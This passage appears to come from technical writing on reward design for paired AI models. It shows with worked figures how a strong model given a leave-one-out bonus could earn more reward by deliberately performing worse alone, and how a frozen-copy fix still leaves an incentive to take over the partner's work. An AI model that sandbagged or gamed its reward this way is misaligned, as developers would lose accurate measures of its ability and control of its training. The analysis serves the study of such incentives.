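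A developer might try to avoid this problem by giving the strong model a bonus equal to the weak model's leave-one-out value. In that example, the strong model would receive 0.82 for the pair's score and 0.02 for its partner's contribution. But the contribution also grows if the strong model gets worse at working alone. If its solo score fell to 0.60 and the pair's to 0.78, the bonus would rise to 0.18 and the total reward from 0.84 to 0.96. The developer could prevent this by measuring the solo score with a frozen copy of the strong model. That score would be a constant for each problem and would cancel out, as in *Compositional RL*, leaving the ordinary shared reward and the same incentive to take over.
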